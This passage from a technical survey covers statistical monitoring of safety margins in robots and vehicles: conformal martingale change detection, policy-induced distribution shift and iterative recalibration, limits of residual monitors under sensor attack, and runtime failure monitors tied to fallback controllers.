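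One remedy is to rank every new score against a fixed reference sample. The p-values are then no longer independent, because an unrepresentative sample distorts them all in the same way. Bets could gain from that distortion even when nothing has changed. The conditional conformal martingale of Shaer and colleagues (2026), as Liu and colleagues describe it, reduces the gain from every bet to allow for this error. With 1,000 reference scores and a 95% confidence band, the average p-value must differ from 0.5 by more than 0.043 before a bet gains on average, so smaller changes may never be detected. The false-alarm limit $\alpha$ also holds only if the reference sample is within its confidence band. If $\alpha$ and the chance of the sample falling outside the band are both 5%, the overall false-alarm limit is 9.75%.

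*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the separate confidence band by calculating the odds of each rank from the ranks already seen, which makes bets at those odds fair without a deduction. For example, 99 reference scores divide the number line into 100 gaps. If nothing has changed and five of the first 100 new scores have landed in the top gap, the chance that the next one lands there is 6 in 200.

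Liu and colleagues added their restarts to the taxed version and compared it with and without them at a 5% false-alarm limit. In simulations where the mean score rose by one standard deviation, the median delay without restarts was 24 observations when the change came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 healthy observations. For the later change, 90% detection took 245 observations without restarts and 72 with them. They also monitored an image classifier's uncertainty about its answers, and corrupted the images after 8,000 clean ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 245 images without restarts and 51 with them.

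Every method kept its false-alarm rate below 5% except the standard conformal martingale in one setting, where the rate was 10%. The 150 runs in that setting combined ten random seeds with 15 kinds of corruption. If all 15 runs with a given seed began with the same clean images, the 10% rate reflects one unlucky seed and is weak evidence against the method.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of standard conformal martingales can grow in proportion to the length of the healthy period. The delay of the usual conformal CUSUM can grow with the square root of the average run length. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give restarted versions of both methods whose delays grow only logarithmically in the same quantities, and prove that this is the best possible rate. For an average run length of 10,000, the square root is 100 and the natural logarithm is 9.2.

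The conformal CUSUM can be slow to detect a change when the gambler splits the money among several bets, because its restarts don't restore the original split. During the healthy period, the bold bets lose almost everything, and most of the remaining money is in the option of not betting. The conformal CUSUM restarts by dividing the current wealth by an earlier value, which leaves the proportions unchanged. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas return to the original split at every restart.

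In one of their simulations, with a 5% false-alarm limit and a mean shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarts shortened the median detection delay about 350-fold when the change came latest. Without restarts, the chosen bet typically cut the evidence to about a third of its value at every healthy step, which explains much of the difference. For methods that adjust their bets, Liu and colleagues found that restarts made delays two to five times shorter after the longest healthy periods. That range is probably a better guide to the gain in practice.

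### Changes that do no harm

An alarm from a conformal martingale means that the data have changed, but the change may not affect the safety margin. The test also assumes that the data were exchangeable before the change. Data recorded in time order can violate this assumption for unimportant reasons, such as small correlations between neighbouring steps. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) suggests adding new observations in shuffled batches, which removes order effects within each batch but requires waiting for the batch to fill. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises a more fundamental doubt about systems that keep learning and produce the monitored scores themselves.

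WATCH is designed to tolerate harmless changes in the inputs. It begins as an ordinary conformal martingale, with a second martingale that monitors only the inputs. When the second one detects a change, WATCH starts to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and weights the old scores accordingly. If wet floors are three times as common as before, old errors from wet floors count for more in the ranking. An alarm after that can mean that the relation between input and outcome has changed or that the estimated weights are poor. An early version of the theorem behind WATCH omitted a condition on how new data may depend on the order of past data. Prinster and colleagues have corrected it, and their main application meets the condition.

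A test on a medical-spending dataset changed the mix of inputs so that coverage rose above its 90% target. The ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, and WATCH did not.

The exceedance test and related methods test the risk itself. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* computes an upper bound on the risk before deployment and a lower bound on the current risk that is valid at all times. An alarm is triggered when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. In one experiment, an image classifier returned sets of possible labels designed to miss the right one at most 10% of the time, and the alarm's tolerance was five percentage points. Of three levels of added fog, only the heaviest consistently triggered the alarm.

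The following table shows which tests should eventually raise an alarm in four situations. The first two tests use the size of the raw error as the score, and errors are larger on wet floors.

| Situation | Conformal martingale | WATCH | Exceedance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors halve everywhere | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Wet floors become common, but the margin is right on every floor | Alarm | No alarm, if the weights are right | No alarm |
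| Brakes wear and stops overrun the margin | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| The stated uncertainty is too small from the first day | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

Errors that are too large from the start are still exchangeable, so a test for change, such as a conformal martingale, cannot detect them. Monitoring a safety margin therefore also requires an exceedance test.

Prinster and colleagues compared how quickly these approaches raise an alarm on three datasets in which the relation between input and outcome changed. The table gives the average number of observations before the alarm over 200 runs, with ordinary conformal intervals. "Coverage" is the test from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, with no tolerance. The restarted conformal version is a Shiryaev–Roberts test, which adds up the evidence from all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM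 uses only the starting point with the most evidence.

| Dataset | Conformal, 1% false alarms | Coverage, 1% false alarms | Conformal with restarts, run length 20,000 | Coverage with restarts, run length 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115 | 475 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 192 | 608 | 157 | 157 |
| Superconductors | 170 | 813 | 142 | 188 |

WATCH's detection delays were within four observations of the ordinary conformal martingale's, so its benefit is fewer needless alarms rather than faster detection. Without restarts, the coverage test took more than three times as long as the conformal martingale to detect the change. With restarts, the two were equally fast on bike rentals and fairly close on medical spending. This suggests that the coverage test was slow mainly because it kept counting data from the healthy period, although the two criteria also limit false alarms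 differently.

When conditions may drift, the risk-tracking test is also slow because it then tests the average risk since monitoring began. Suppose the risk is 5% for 1,000 steps and then rises to 20%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the average must reach 10% before an alarm is justified, which takes another 500 steps even if the test is perfect. An engineer who monitors a safety margin should therefore test the risk at each step against the accepted limit, and restart the test regularly.

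## When the controller or an attacker shapes the evidence

The monitors described so far don't account for how the errors arise. In a control system, the margin affects how the controller acts, and those actions affect which errors occur. Engineers therefore judge the margin using errors that it helped produce. Anyone who tampers with the sensors can influence the errors too.

### How a new margin makes old data obsolete

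A car predicts that pedestrians on the pavement will keep walking straight, and at first it keeps only a fixed clearance. An engineer records how far the pedestrians stray from their predicted positions. Of the pedestrians, 98% keep walking and mostly stray by a few tenths of a metre, while 2% step off the kerb and stray by 1.5 m or more. Because 95% of all the deviations are within 0.4 m, the engineer adds 0.4 m to the car's clearance.

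Pedestrians notice the wider gap, and now 10% of them step off the kerb. If the others walk as before, 13% of deviations exceed the 0.4 m bound, up from 5%. A 95% bound now has to be at least 1.5 m. If the engineer adopts one, the gap widens again and the pedestrians may change their behaviour again.

The engineer measured and calculated everything correctly. More data recorded under the old clearance would have given the same 0.4 m. Researchers call this effect policy-induced distribution shift, where a policy is the rule a controller uses to choose its actions.

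In their 2025 simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues gave pedestrians the opposite reaction. They move away from the car, at 0.1 m/s from a distance of 3 m and 0.5 m/s from 1 m, and the car's predictions ignore this. One rule the team tested starts with a very large margin, measures the prediction errors and uses the resulting bound as the next margin. The car records small errors from far away, so the rule cuts the margin. The car then drives closer, the pedestrians move away faster, and coverage falls to nearly zero against a target of 90%. Coverage recovers only when the margin stops changing.

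Low coverage does not necessarily mean collisions. In this simulation, pedestrians outside the bound have usually moved further from the car than predicted, whereas in the street example they have stepped towards it.

### A bound that fails under the next controller

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct a case in which the calibration runs are all safe but the controller built from them always fails. In terms of the cliff robot, let $x$ be the distance to the edge in metres and $u$ the command. The controller's model assumes the distance changes at the rate $u$, but the true rate is $-(1+x)u$. A positive command therefore moves the robot towards the edge, although the model predicts it will move away.

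The engineers calibrate with a constant command of −0.3. The robot starts 0 to 1 m from the edge and moves away from it on every run. In 90% of runs, the model error over two seconds is at most 1.34 m/s, and a control barrier function uses this bound as its margin. With a decay rate of 0.5, it requires a command of at least $1.34 - 0.5x$, where $x$ is the distance from the edge. This should be safe according to the model, but the real robot goes over the edge within 0.7 seconds from every starting point.

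The model error has size $(2+x)|u|$, so it grows with the command. The calibration runs used a command of 0.3, while the new controller starts with at least 0.84. Under the new controller, the model error reaches at least twice the bound on every run. Few engineers would deploy a model with the steering reversed, so the example proves that such a failure is possible but not that it is common.

### Places a cautious robot never goes

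Suppose the cliff robot's range sensor works well until the robot is 0.9 m from the edge. Closer in, it overestimates the distance by a growing amount, and at the edge it reads 0.5 m. With a margin of 0.93 m, the robot almost never enters the last 0.9 m. After 10,000 stops without an exceedance, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the exceedance rate is below 0.03%.

That figure applies only to the places where the robot stopped. If 20 of the 10,000 stops were inside the strip, 20 clean results rule out only failure rates above about 14% there. If none were, the record contains no evidence about the strip. An engineer who relies on the clean record to reduce the margin to 0.31 m sends the robot over the edge, because the sensor never reads that low before the robot falls.

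More monitoring under the same margin doesn't solve the problem. E-value tests remain valid when earlier errors influence later actions, but they too use only data from what the robot does. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs might flag the strip once the robot enters it, if the readings there look unusual. Before reducing the margin, the engineer should count the observations in each zone the robot would newly enter and collect the missing ones where a failure does no harm, for instance with a line of tape on a flat floor standing in for the drop. The test must reproduce the cause of the error, so tape won't work if the drop itself makes the sensor misread.

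Interventions can hide failures. If a safety driver brakes before the car gets too close to a pedestrian, the log shows no collision and perhaps no exceedance. The engineer should log both the prediction and what the pedestrian actually did, and count interventions separately. Even then, the braking may have changed what the pedestrian did next.

### Iterating until the margin and the data agree

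One remedy is to run the system with the current margin, recalibrate on the new errors and repeat until the margin stops changing. Let $T(r)$ be the bound that the errors require when the controller uses margin $r$. The engineer is looking for a fixed point, a margin $r^*$ with

$$T(r^*) = r^*.$$

At this margin, the data that justify the margin come from the same policy that uses it.

Suppose pedestrians move away from the car, so the required bound falls as the margin grows: $T(r) = 1.2 - 0.5r$ metres. The fixed point is 0.8 m. Starting from 2 m, the successive margins are 0.2, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.875 m. They approach 0.8 m, but every second one is too small, starting with the 0.2 m margin, which is 0.9 m less than the required 1.1 m.

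*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses this approach with model predictive control, in a setting where other agents can react to the controlled vehicle. The first data come from a controller with no uncertainty margin. Running such a controller is harmless in simulation but hard to justify on a road. The convergence theorem requires the product of two constants to be below one. The first limits how much the behaviour of all the agents, including the controlled vehicle, changes when the margin changes, and the second limits how much the calibrated bound changes when that behaviour changes. The safety guarantee covers only the final policy, not the intermediate ones.

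Both constants are hard to know. The first depends on how people react. Binny and Dixit argue that the second is at most one under mild assumptions. The street example contradicts this, because a bound that depends on rare behaviour can jump when that behaviour becomes slightly more common. Binny and Dixit measure a change in behaviour by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance trajectories must move to turn the old behaviour into the new. When an extra 8% of pedestrians step off the kerb, this distance is about 0.1 m, but the 95% bound jumps from 0.4 m to at least 1.5 m, so the second constant would have to be about 11.

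Binny and Dixit report success rates up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods in simulations with two and three agents. These results support the method's usefulness in those simulations but do not confirm that the convergence condition holds for real pedestrians.

### Bounding the effect of the next change

To protect the intermediate policies too, the 2025 method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues adds an allowance for the change in behaviour before the new policy runs. Let $r_j$ be the current margin and $q_j$ the bound calibrated on data collected with it. The method assumes that changing the margin by one metre changes no error score by more than $\kappa$ metres. A safe next margin must then satisfy

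$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

The new margin appears on both sides because it affects the behaviour it has to cover. If $\kappa < 1$, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \le r_j,\\[2mm] \dfrac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j. \end{cases}$$

The next table applies this rule to the previous example, where the true $\kappa$ is 0.5. Each entry gives the margin in metres, with the bound it needed in brackets. All four columns start from 2 m.

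| Update | No allowance | $\kappa = 0.2$ (too small) | $\kappa = 0.5$ (correct) | $\kappa = 0.8$ (too large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 (1.10) | 0.50 (0.95) | 0.80 (0.80) | 1.00 (0.70) |
| Second | 1.10 (0.65) | 1.06 (0.67) | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.83 (0.78) |
| Third | 0.65 (0.88) | 0.73 (0.83) | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.81 (0.80) |

Overestimating $\kappa$ only slows the reduction of the margin, but underestimating it makes the first and third margins too small. The guarantee therefore depends on a value of $\kappa$ that is not too low.

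The constant is a product of two others, $\kappa = \beta_T L_U$. $L_U$ bounds how much the planned actions change when the margin changes. Engineers can compute it for some well-behaved planners, but other planners can change their actions abruptly, for example by switching from passing on the left to passing on the right. $\beta_T$ bounds how much the other agents' movements change when the actions change. Engineers can only estimate it from observed behaviour, and the agents may react more strongly in situations nobody has recorded.

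The worst-case formula for $\beta_T$ in the 2026 controller work also grows exponentially with the length of the run. If small differences can grow at a rate of one per second, the exponential factor is 7.4 after two seconds and about 163,000 after twelve. A cautious calculation for a long run will therefore often give a $\kappa$ above one, where the closed-form rule does not apply. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating $\beta_T$ from data instead, which somewhat reduces confidence in the guarantee.

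In the car simulation, the margin settled near 0.78 m and coverage stayed at its target. Rules that calibrated only once used a margin of about 0.54 m and had almost no coverage. In a second test, one drone flew among five others. The margin fell from 8 m to about 1 m with coverage above 90% and no collisions, but the simpler rules had no collisions either. The researchers explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so changing the margin barely affected their behaviour. They set $\kappa$ to 0.6 in this test, although their theorem proves convergence only when $\kappa$ is below one third. The margin still settled, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

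The 2026 work applies the same rule to errors in a robot's model of its own motion. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a coverage target of 90%, calibrating once gave 66.8% coverage, recalibrating without an allowance gave 87.2%, and the full method gave 99.8%. All three were safe on every run. The experiment confirms that the method protects coverage but gives no evidence that it prevents collisions. One likely reason they were all safe is that the margin is set as if every model error pointed straight at the obstacle, so many errors larger than the bound do no harm.

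Some of the excess coverage comes from the small sample. To be 95% confident of 90% coverage with 200 calibration runs, the method uses the 198th smallest error, where ordinary conformal prediction would use the 181st.

### Teams of robots, and bounds for each region

When robots work together, one robot's margin affects the others' errors. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, treat each mission as one observation because the robots' errors within a mission depend on one another. If five robots track a target and the designers allow one of them to exceed its bound, the mission's score is the second largest of the five errors. To have 95% confidence in 95% coverage, the team needs at least 59 missions, regardless of how many robots take part in each.

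Their method also needs a limit on how much the scores can change, and the engineer must know that limit before each update. If no new margin satisfies the conditions, the robots return to the conservative margin they started with, which must be safe in every round. The 2025 method also needs a safe first margin. An engineer can often get one by choosing a very large margin, provided the robot can still move and the wider gap does not itself encourage risky behaviour.

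In *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) make the pedestrian forecast depend on the car's planned actions, so that the predictor can learn some of the pedestrian's reaction to the car. For the remaining error, they divide the possible situations into regions and calibrate a separate bound in each. The new policy may still produce a different mix of situations within a region than the old one did. To allow for this, they assume that the error distribution changes by at most $L_R$ per unit of distance between situations, and raise the calibration level by $L_R$ times the region's width.

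For example, if the accepted miss rate is 5% and this product is 2%, the engineer uses the 97% bound from that region. The product must be smaller than the accepted miss rate, so rapidly changing behaviour requires small regions. Each region needs at least 33 cases of its own for a finite conformal bound at the 97% level. A situation includes the positions of the car and the pedestrian and the car's planned actions. Dividing six such quantities into ten ranges each gives a million regions.

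Wang and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing. The smoothness assumption is least plausible in these situations, when the car most needs the bound. They report success rates above 99.5% in simulations with several pedestrians, at higher average speeds than the methods they compared theirs with.

### Reweighting old data for a new policy

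If the engineer knows how often the old and new policies choose each action, the old data can be used to estimate the new policy's risk. An action that the new policy takes six times as often counts six times as much. For a loss $\ell$, such as 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, the calculation is

$$E_{\text{new}}[\ell] = E_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A\mid X)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A\mid X)}\,\ell\right],$$

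where $\pi(A\mid X)$ is the probability that a policy chooses action $A$ in situation $X$.

Suppose the old policy passes close to pedestrians 10% of the time and the new one does so 60% of the time. If the exceedance risk is 20% for close passes and 1% for wide ones, the overall risk is 2.9% under the old policy and 12.4% under the new one. The engineer can calculate the new policy's risk before it drives at all. If the accepted risk is 5%, an intermediate policy that passes close 21% of the time would meet it.

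Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, find such compromises automatically. They limit the probability of each action to $\beta$ times its probability under a safe policy, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \propto \min\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x)\}.$$

Increasing $\beta$ moves from the safe policy to the new policy, and the compromise above has $\beta \approx 1.07$. The method starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it as long as the weighted risk, plus an allowance for the next unseen case, stays within the accepted limit.

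The resulting guarantee does not require a limit on how sharply pedestrians react. With an accepted risk $\alpha$ and a maximum loss $B$, the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ would change, in relative terms, if one observation in the calibration data were replaced. The theorem assumes exact weights. These are too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

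The method needs a safe policy and the probability of every action under both policies. Many controllers, including the usual forms of model predictive control and control barrier functions, always choose the same action in the same situation, so their data contain nothing about the alternatives. The designer would have to add some randomness. An action that the safe policy never takes has probability zero under the compromise policy for every $\beta$. This keeps the robot out of situations with no data, but also prevents it from learning about them.

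Reweighting becomes unreliable on long runs because the ratios for successive actions multiply. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to choose each of 50 actions in a run, that run gets a weight of about 9,100, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. The method also assumes that the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same distribution of outcomes. If pedestrians learn over several months that these cars always stop, reweighting the old data can't correct for the change.

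Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing data for regression models and on designing sequences that imitate biological molecules. In the first task, the method kept constraint violations at the 20% target and sometimes produced more accurate models than unrestricted selection. In the second, more than 80% of proposed sequences became infeasible without the method. Neither task involved a moving robot or vehicle, so the experiments provide little evidence of how the method would perform over hundreds of linked control steps.

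### What a residual monitor can miss under attack

A residual is the difference between a measurement and the filter's prediction of it. A residual monitor raises an alarm when residuals are too large, so it tests only whether measurements and predictions agree. As with the drone tracker described earlier, residuals can stay small when the readings are consistently wrong. The monitor therefore cannot detect an attacker who alters the readings but keeps them consistent with the predictions.

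The filter's own equations limit the damage possible without an alarm in some systems. Take one state variable and a filter with a constant gain $K$, the fraction of each residual that it adds to its next prediction. The prediction error $e$ changes according to

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + w_t - K r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the residual, $w_t$ is ordinary disturbance and $a$ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step. If the alarm sounds whenever $|r_t|$ exceeds $\tau$, the residuals can add at most $K\tau$ to the error at each step. For $0 \le a < 1$, their total contribution without an alarm is at most

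$$\frac{K\tau}{1-a}.$$

This holds whatever the cause of the false readings. With a gain of 0.1 and an alarm threshold of 1 m, the limit on how far they can move the estimate from the truth is 1 m if $a = 0.9$. But a robot's position does not drift back to where it was, so $a = 1$ and the contributions add up without limit. At ten steps a second, the estimate could move away from the truth by up to 1 m every second with no alarm. In a linear Kalman filter, the false readings would not change the stated standard deviation, so the safety margin would stay the same.

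A monitor that also checks the average residual limits drift more tightly. If it allows an average of at most 0.1 m over 100 steps, the possible drift falls to about 0.1 m per second. A stricter limit reduces the drift further but causes more false alarms, and no limit above zero stops the drift completely.

Extra sensors help only if the same attack or fault cannot affect them all. If two sensors measuring the same distance disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A majority vote can correct one false reading among three sensors, or two among five. If at least half the sensors give the same false reading, no voting rule can reliably identify the true value.

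Sensors used to check each other should not share the same causes of error. Two cameras on the same network, or two receivers that use the same radio signal, can fail together. A wheel counter and a laser scanner share fewer causes of error, though the wheel counter's own errors accumulate. Designers can also add small random variations to the commands and check that the readings respond to them. This can expose readings that have stopped following the real motion, but not a sensor that follows it with a constant offset.

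Noise limits how small an offset a monitor can reliably detect, even when its sensors are independent and uncompromised. Suppose two position sensors have standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.4 m, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. An alarm at 1.55 m is false about once in 500 comparisons, but it detects an offset in one sensor with 99.9% probability only if the offset is at least 3.09 m. Averaging 25 independent comparisons reduces that to 0.62 m. To withstand such an offset, the cliff robot needs at least 0.62 m added to its ordinary 0.93 m margin, and more if it can travel far while the monitor collects the comparisons.

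A sensor aimed at the floor in front of the wheels offers a different kind of protection by cutting the motor when it no longer detects the floor. It does not use the position estimate, so false position readings do not affect it. It must detect a drop far enough ahead for the robot to stop, and its wiring should not pass through the computer that the attacker may control.

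## Detecting failure before the outcome is known

During development, a simulator or test track supplies the true positions for checking a camera-based position estimate. In operation, the true position is usually unknown, so engineers cannot count exceedances as they happen. They have to rely on signals that the system can compute immediately and that tend to change when errors grow. These signals do not measure the error directly, so each requires an assumption about how it relates to the error.

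### Four substitutes for the true error

A common substitute is a score for how unfamiliar the input is. One way to get this score is with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on the same images as the position network reconstructs similar images well and others badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score. This assumes that the position network makes larger errors on images unlike its training images. The assumption is wrong if the network is still accurate on a new image, perhaps because only the colour of the sky has changed, or if it produces a bad estimate from a familiar-looking image.

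Disagreement within an ensemble is closer to the quantity of interest because it is measured between position estimates rather than images. However, it doesn't reveal mistakes that the networks share.

Comparing two sensors works if no single cause affects both, and it reveals only the errors that the second sensor can measure. A wheel counter measures changes in position, so it can expose a camera estimate that jumps 2 m in a tenth of a second, but not one that has been 0.5 m off since the start. The second source can also be another model. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds information from large general-purpose vision models to catch people that an object detector missed while the detector's internal signals looked normal. A dirty lens could still mislead both the detector and the vision models.

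*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three complementary types and tests them on runway detection during landing. One type looks for unfamiliar inputs, another looks for abnormal behaviour inside the model, and the third checks whether the system is within the operating conditions it was designed for.

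Designers sometimes prove that a controller is safe under stated assumptions, for example that the vehicle moves as the model predicts and that sensor errors stay within a bound. The proof applies while those assumptions hold, so a monitor can check them without waiting for the outcome. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the estimates. If two independent assumptions each have a 90% probability of holding, the probability that both hold is 81%. If a system needs only one of two independent sensors, and each has a 90% probability of working, the probability that at least one works is 99%. A shared cause of failure changes both figures. If the two failures always occur together, both probabilities are 90%, so 81% is too cautious and 99% is overconfident.

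Ruchkin and colleagues tested combining two monitors on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The proof assumed the gentler of two slopes, so the car's motion no longer matched the model on the steeper one. In 78% of comparisons between a safe run and an unsafe one, the product of the two monitors' outputs was higher for the safe run, compared with 70% and 67% for the separate monitors. But in its worst probability range, the product overstated the chance of success by 18 percentage points. Combining the monitors hardly helped on an underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline, where the figure was 82% for the product and 80% for the better single monitor.

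Checks on assumptions can raise needless alarms, because a broken assumption doesn't always cause a failure. They also can't cover an assumption that nobody wrote down.

### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but dangerous

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot, not on one learned component. A simulation by Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, shows why. They trained a small race car's perception network on round obstacles, then gave it much larger squares, triangles and stars. With no allowance for estimation error, the car still reached its goal in 63.6% of 1,000 runs, got stuck in 18.4% and collided in 18.0%. Stopping at every unfamiliar obstacle would have prevented the collisions, but it would also have ended the nearly two thirds of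 runs in which the car reached its goal.

The opposite case is a familiar input with changed dynamics, as with the worn brakes described earlier. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) simulated four-legged and humanoid robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. The stairs and slopes were unchanged, so a monitor that checked only the terrain would have detected nothing unusual. They compared several predictors of which hazards a damaged robot could still cross, scoring each by how often it ranked a successful crossing above a failed one, with 50% expected from guessing.

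| Information about the damaged robot | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Model from before the damage | 60% | 61% |
| Average over many damaged robots | 67% | 75% |
| Two low-risk test movements | 87% | 86% |
| Four trials on every hazard | 87% | 85% |

The old model did worse than an average that used no information about the particular robot. Two test movements worked about as well as trying every hazard four times, and caused fewer than 0.1 falls per robot instead of 16 to 18. The test movements work because a weak knee also changes how the robot walks on easy ground. A fault that appears only on stairs would not show up in them.

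### A monitor tied to a fallback

An early warning is useful only if the system can still respond safely. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore designed the controller and the monitor together in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. In their main test, a simulated aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network uses camera images to estimate its heading and its distance from the centre line. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. When rain started 20 seconds into a run, the estimates immediately got worse, and without the new method the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs shown.

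The design allows a perception error of at most 1.3 m in position and 7° in heading, and any larger error counts as a fault. Model predictive control keeps the aircraft safe for every error within these limits, and at each step it computes two plans. The nominal plan follows the runway using the camera. The fallback plan must brake to a stop without leaving the runway, using only the wheel encoders, which measure speed. Both plans begin with the same action, so after taking it the aircraft can still complete the fallback if the monitor raises an alarm.

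Keeping the fallback available limits how far the aircraft can stray from the centre line, because it must stay within 6 m of the line even while braking. Suppose it needs 20 m to stop in a straight line. A heading error of 7° would carry it 2.4 m sideways over that distance, and its estimated position may already be off by 1.3 m. So even if the aircraft appears to be pointing straight down the runway, its estimated position has to stay within about 2.3 m of the centre line. A larger error bound would leave less room, but a smaller one would trigger the fallback more often.

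Two drone simulations show what can happen without a fallback plan. In one, an ordinary robust controller, designed as if the camera would keep working, crashed when the camera failed during a landing. In the other, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. One controller began searching for a fallback only after the camera failed, and the drone came down on the road. The fallback-safe controller slowed the drone before the road and crossed only once it had a plan that would reach the far side without the camera.

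The aircraft's monitor uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its anomaly score. To set the alarm threshold, Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 runs in varied weather and noted the score at the first fault in each run that had one. With 99 such scores and an accepted miss rate of 5%, for example, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If new faults come from the same distribution, the next one has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. Using one score per run avoids correlation between steps in the same run.

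With $n$ recorded faults, the published bound is slightly looser:

$$P(\text{no alarm by the first fault} \mid \text{fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \mathrm{TV}.$$

$\delta$ is the miss rate used to set the threshold, and TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new faults, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. TV is zero if the weather conditions follow the same distribution and the calibration runs use the same controller, with a supervisor that knows the true error and triggers the fallback at the first fault. The bound holds however poor the anomaly score is, because a score unrelated to the error would only cause more false alarms.

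In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed below the accepted limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms for limits as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, and the rest were stopped unnecessarily.

Sinha and colleagues stress that calibration needed far fewer samples than training the network. They compare 100 calibration runs with 40,000 training images, but each run contains many images with known true positions, so the difference in the amount of data is smaller than those figures imply. Calibration also requires runs with a fault, and guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a thousand would take at least 999 of them.

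### Widening the margin as uncertainty rises

A threshold gives the controller only two modes, normal operation and fallback. ATOM-CBF instead lets the margin grow continuously with a score $u(y)$ for epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of relevant training data rather than from sensor noise. Yun and Azizan first find the worst ratio of error to score on familiar data. For the $j$-th estimated quantity, with estimates $\hat x_{ij}$ and true values $x_{ij}$, it is

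$$\varphi_j = \max_i \frac{|\hat x_{ij} - x_{ij}|}{u(y_i)}.$$

For a new measurement $y$ with uncertainty score $u(y)$, the assumed error is $\varphi_j u(y)$, where $\varphi_j$ is the largest ratio of error to score in the old data. A control barrier function uses the combined size of these errors as its safety margin, so the robot acts more cautiously when the score rises. Yun and Azizan note that a conformal quantile of the ratios would lose its guarantee on unfamiliar data. Using the maximum instead does not restore the guarantee, because new data can have larger errors than the old data did at the same score.

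They tried two sources for the score, an ensemble of five networks and SCOD. SCOD needs only one network and compares each input's effect on that network with a compressed summary of the training data. The table gives the race car's results with unfamiliar obstacles, from 1,000 runs per method.

| Method | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided | True distance inside the assumed error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
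| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 21% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70% |

With SCOD, the assumed range missed the true distance about four times in five, so the margin was not a valid error bound, yet the car never collided. Like the robot in the maze simulation described earlier, the car probably stayed safe because the barrier function assumes that every error has its worst possible effect. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 0.3% for obstacles of these kinds.

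The ensemble seems cautious partly because its score is the variance of the five estimates rather than their standard deviation. Tripling the disagreement therefore makes the margin nine times as wide. Yun and Azizan report that scores were often at least ten times as high on unfamiliar obstacles as on familiar ones. A tenfold increase would widen a typical distance allowance from 0.18 m to 1.8 m. With standard deviations, the increase would be about 3.2-fold, close to SCOD's 2.5-fold.

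Before computing the ratios, Yun and Azizan discard calibration cases whose scores are far from the average. With SCOD, keeping all cases more than doubled the distance ratio and reduced the success rate from 96.1% to 28.3%. They describe the discarded outliers as cases with very low scores but appreciable errors, so these are the cases where the score was misleading. In the worst of them, a margin based on the ratio computed without the outliers would have been less than half the actual distance error.

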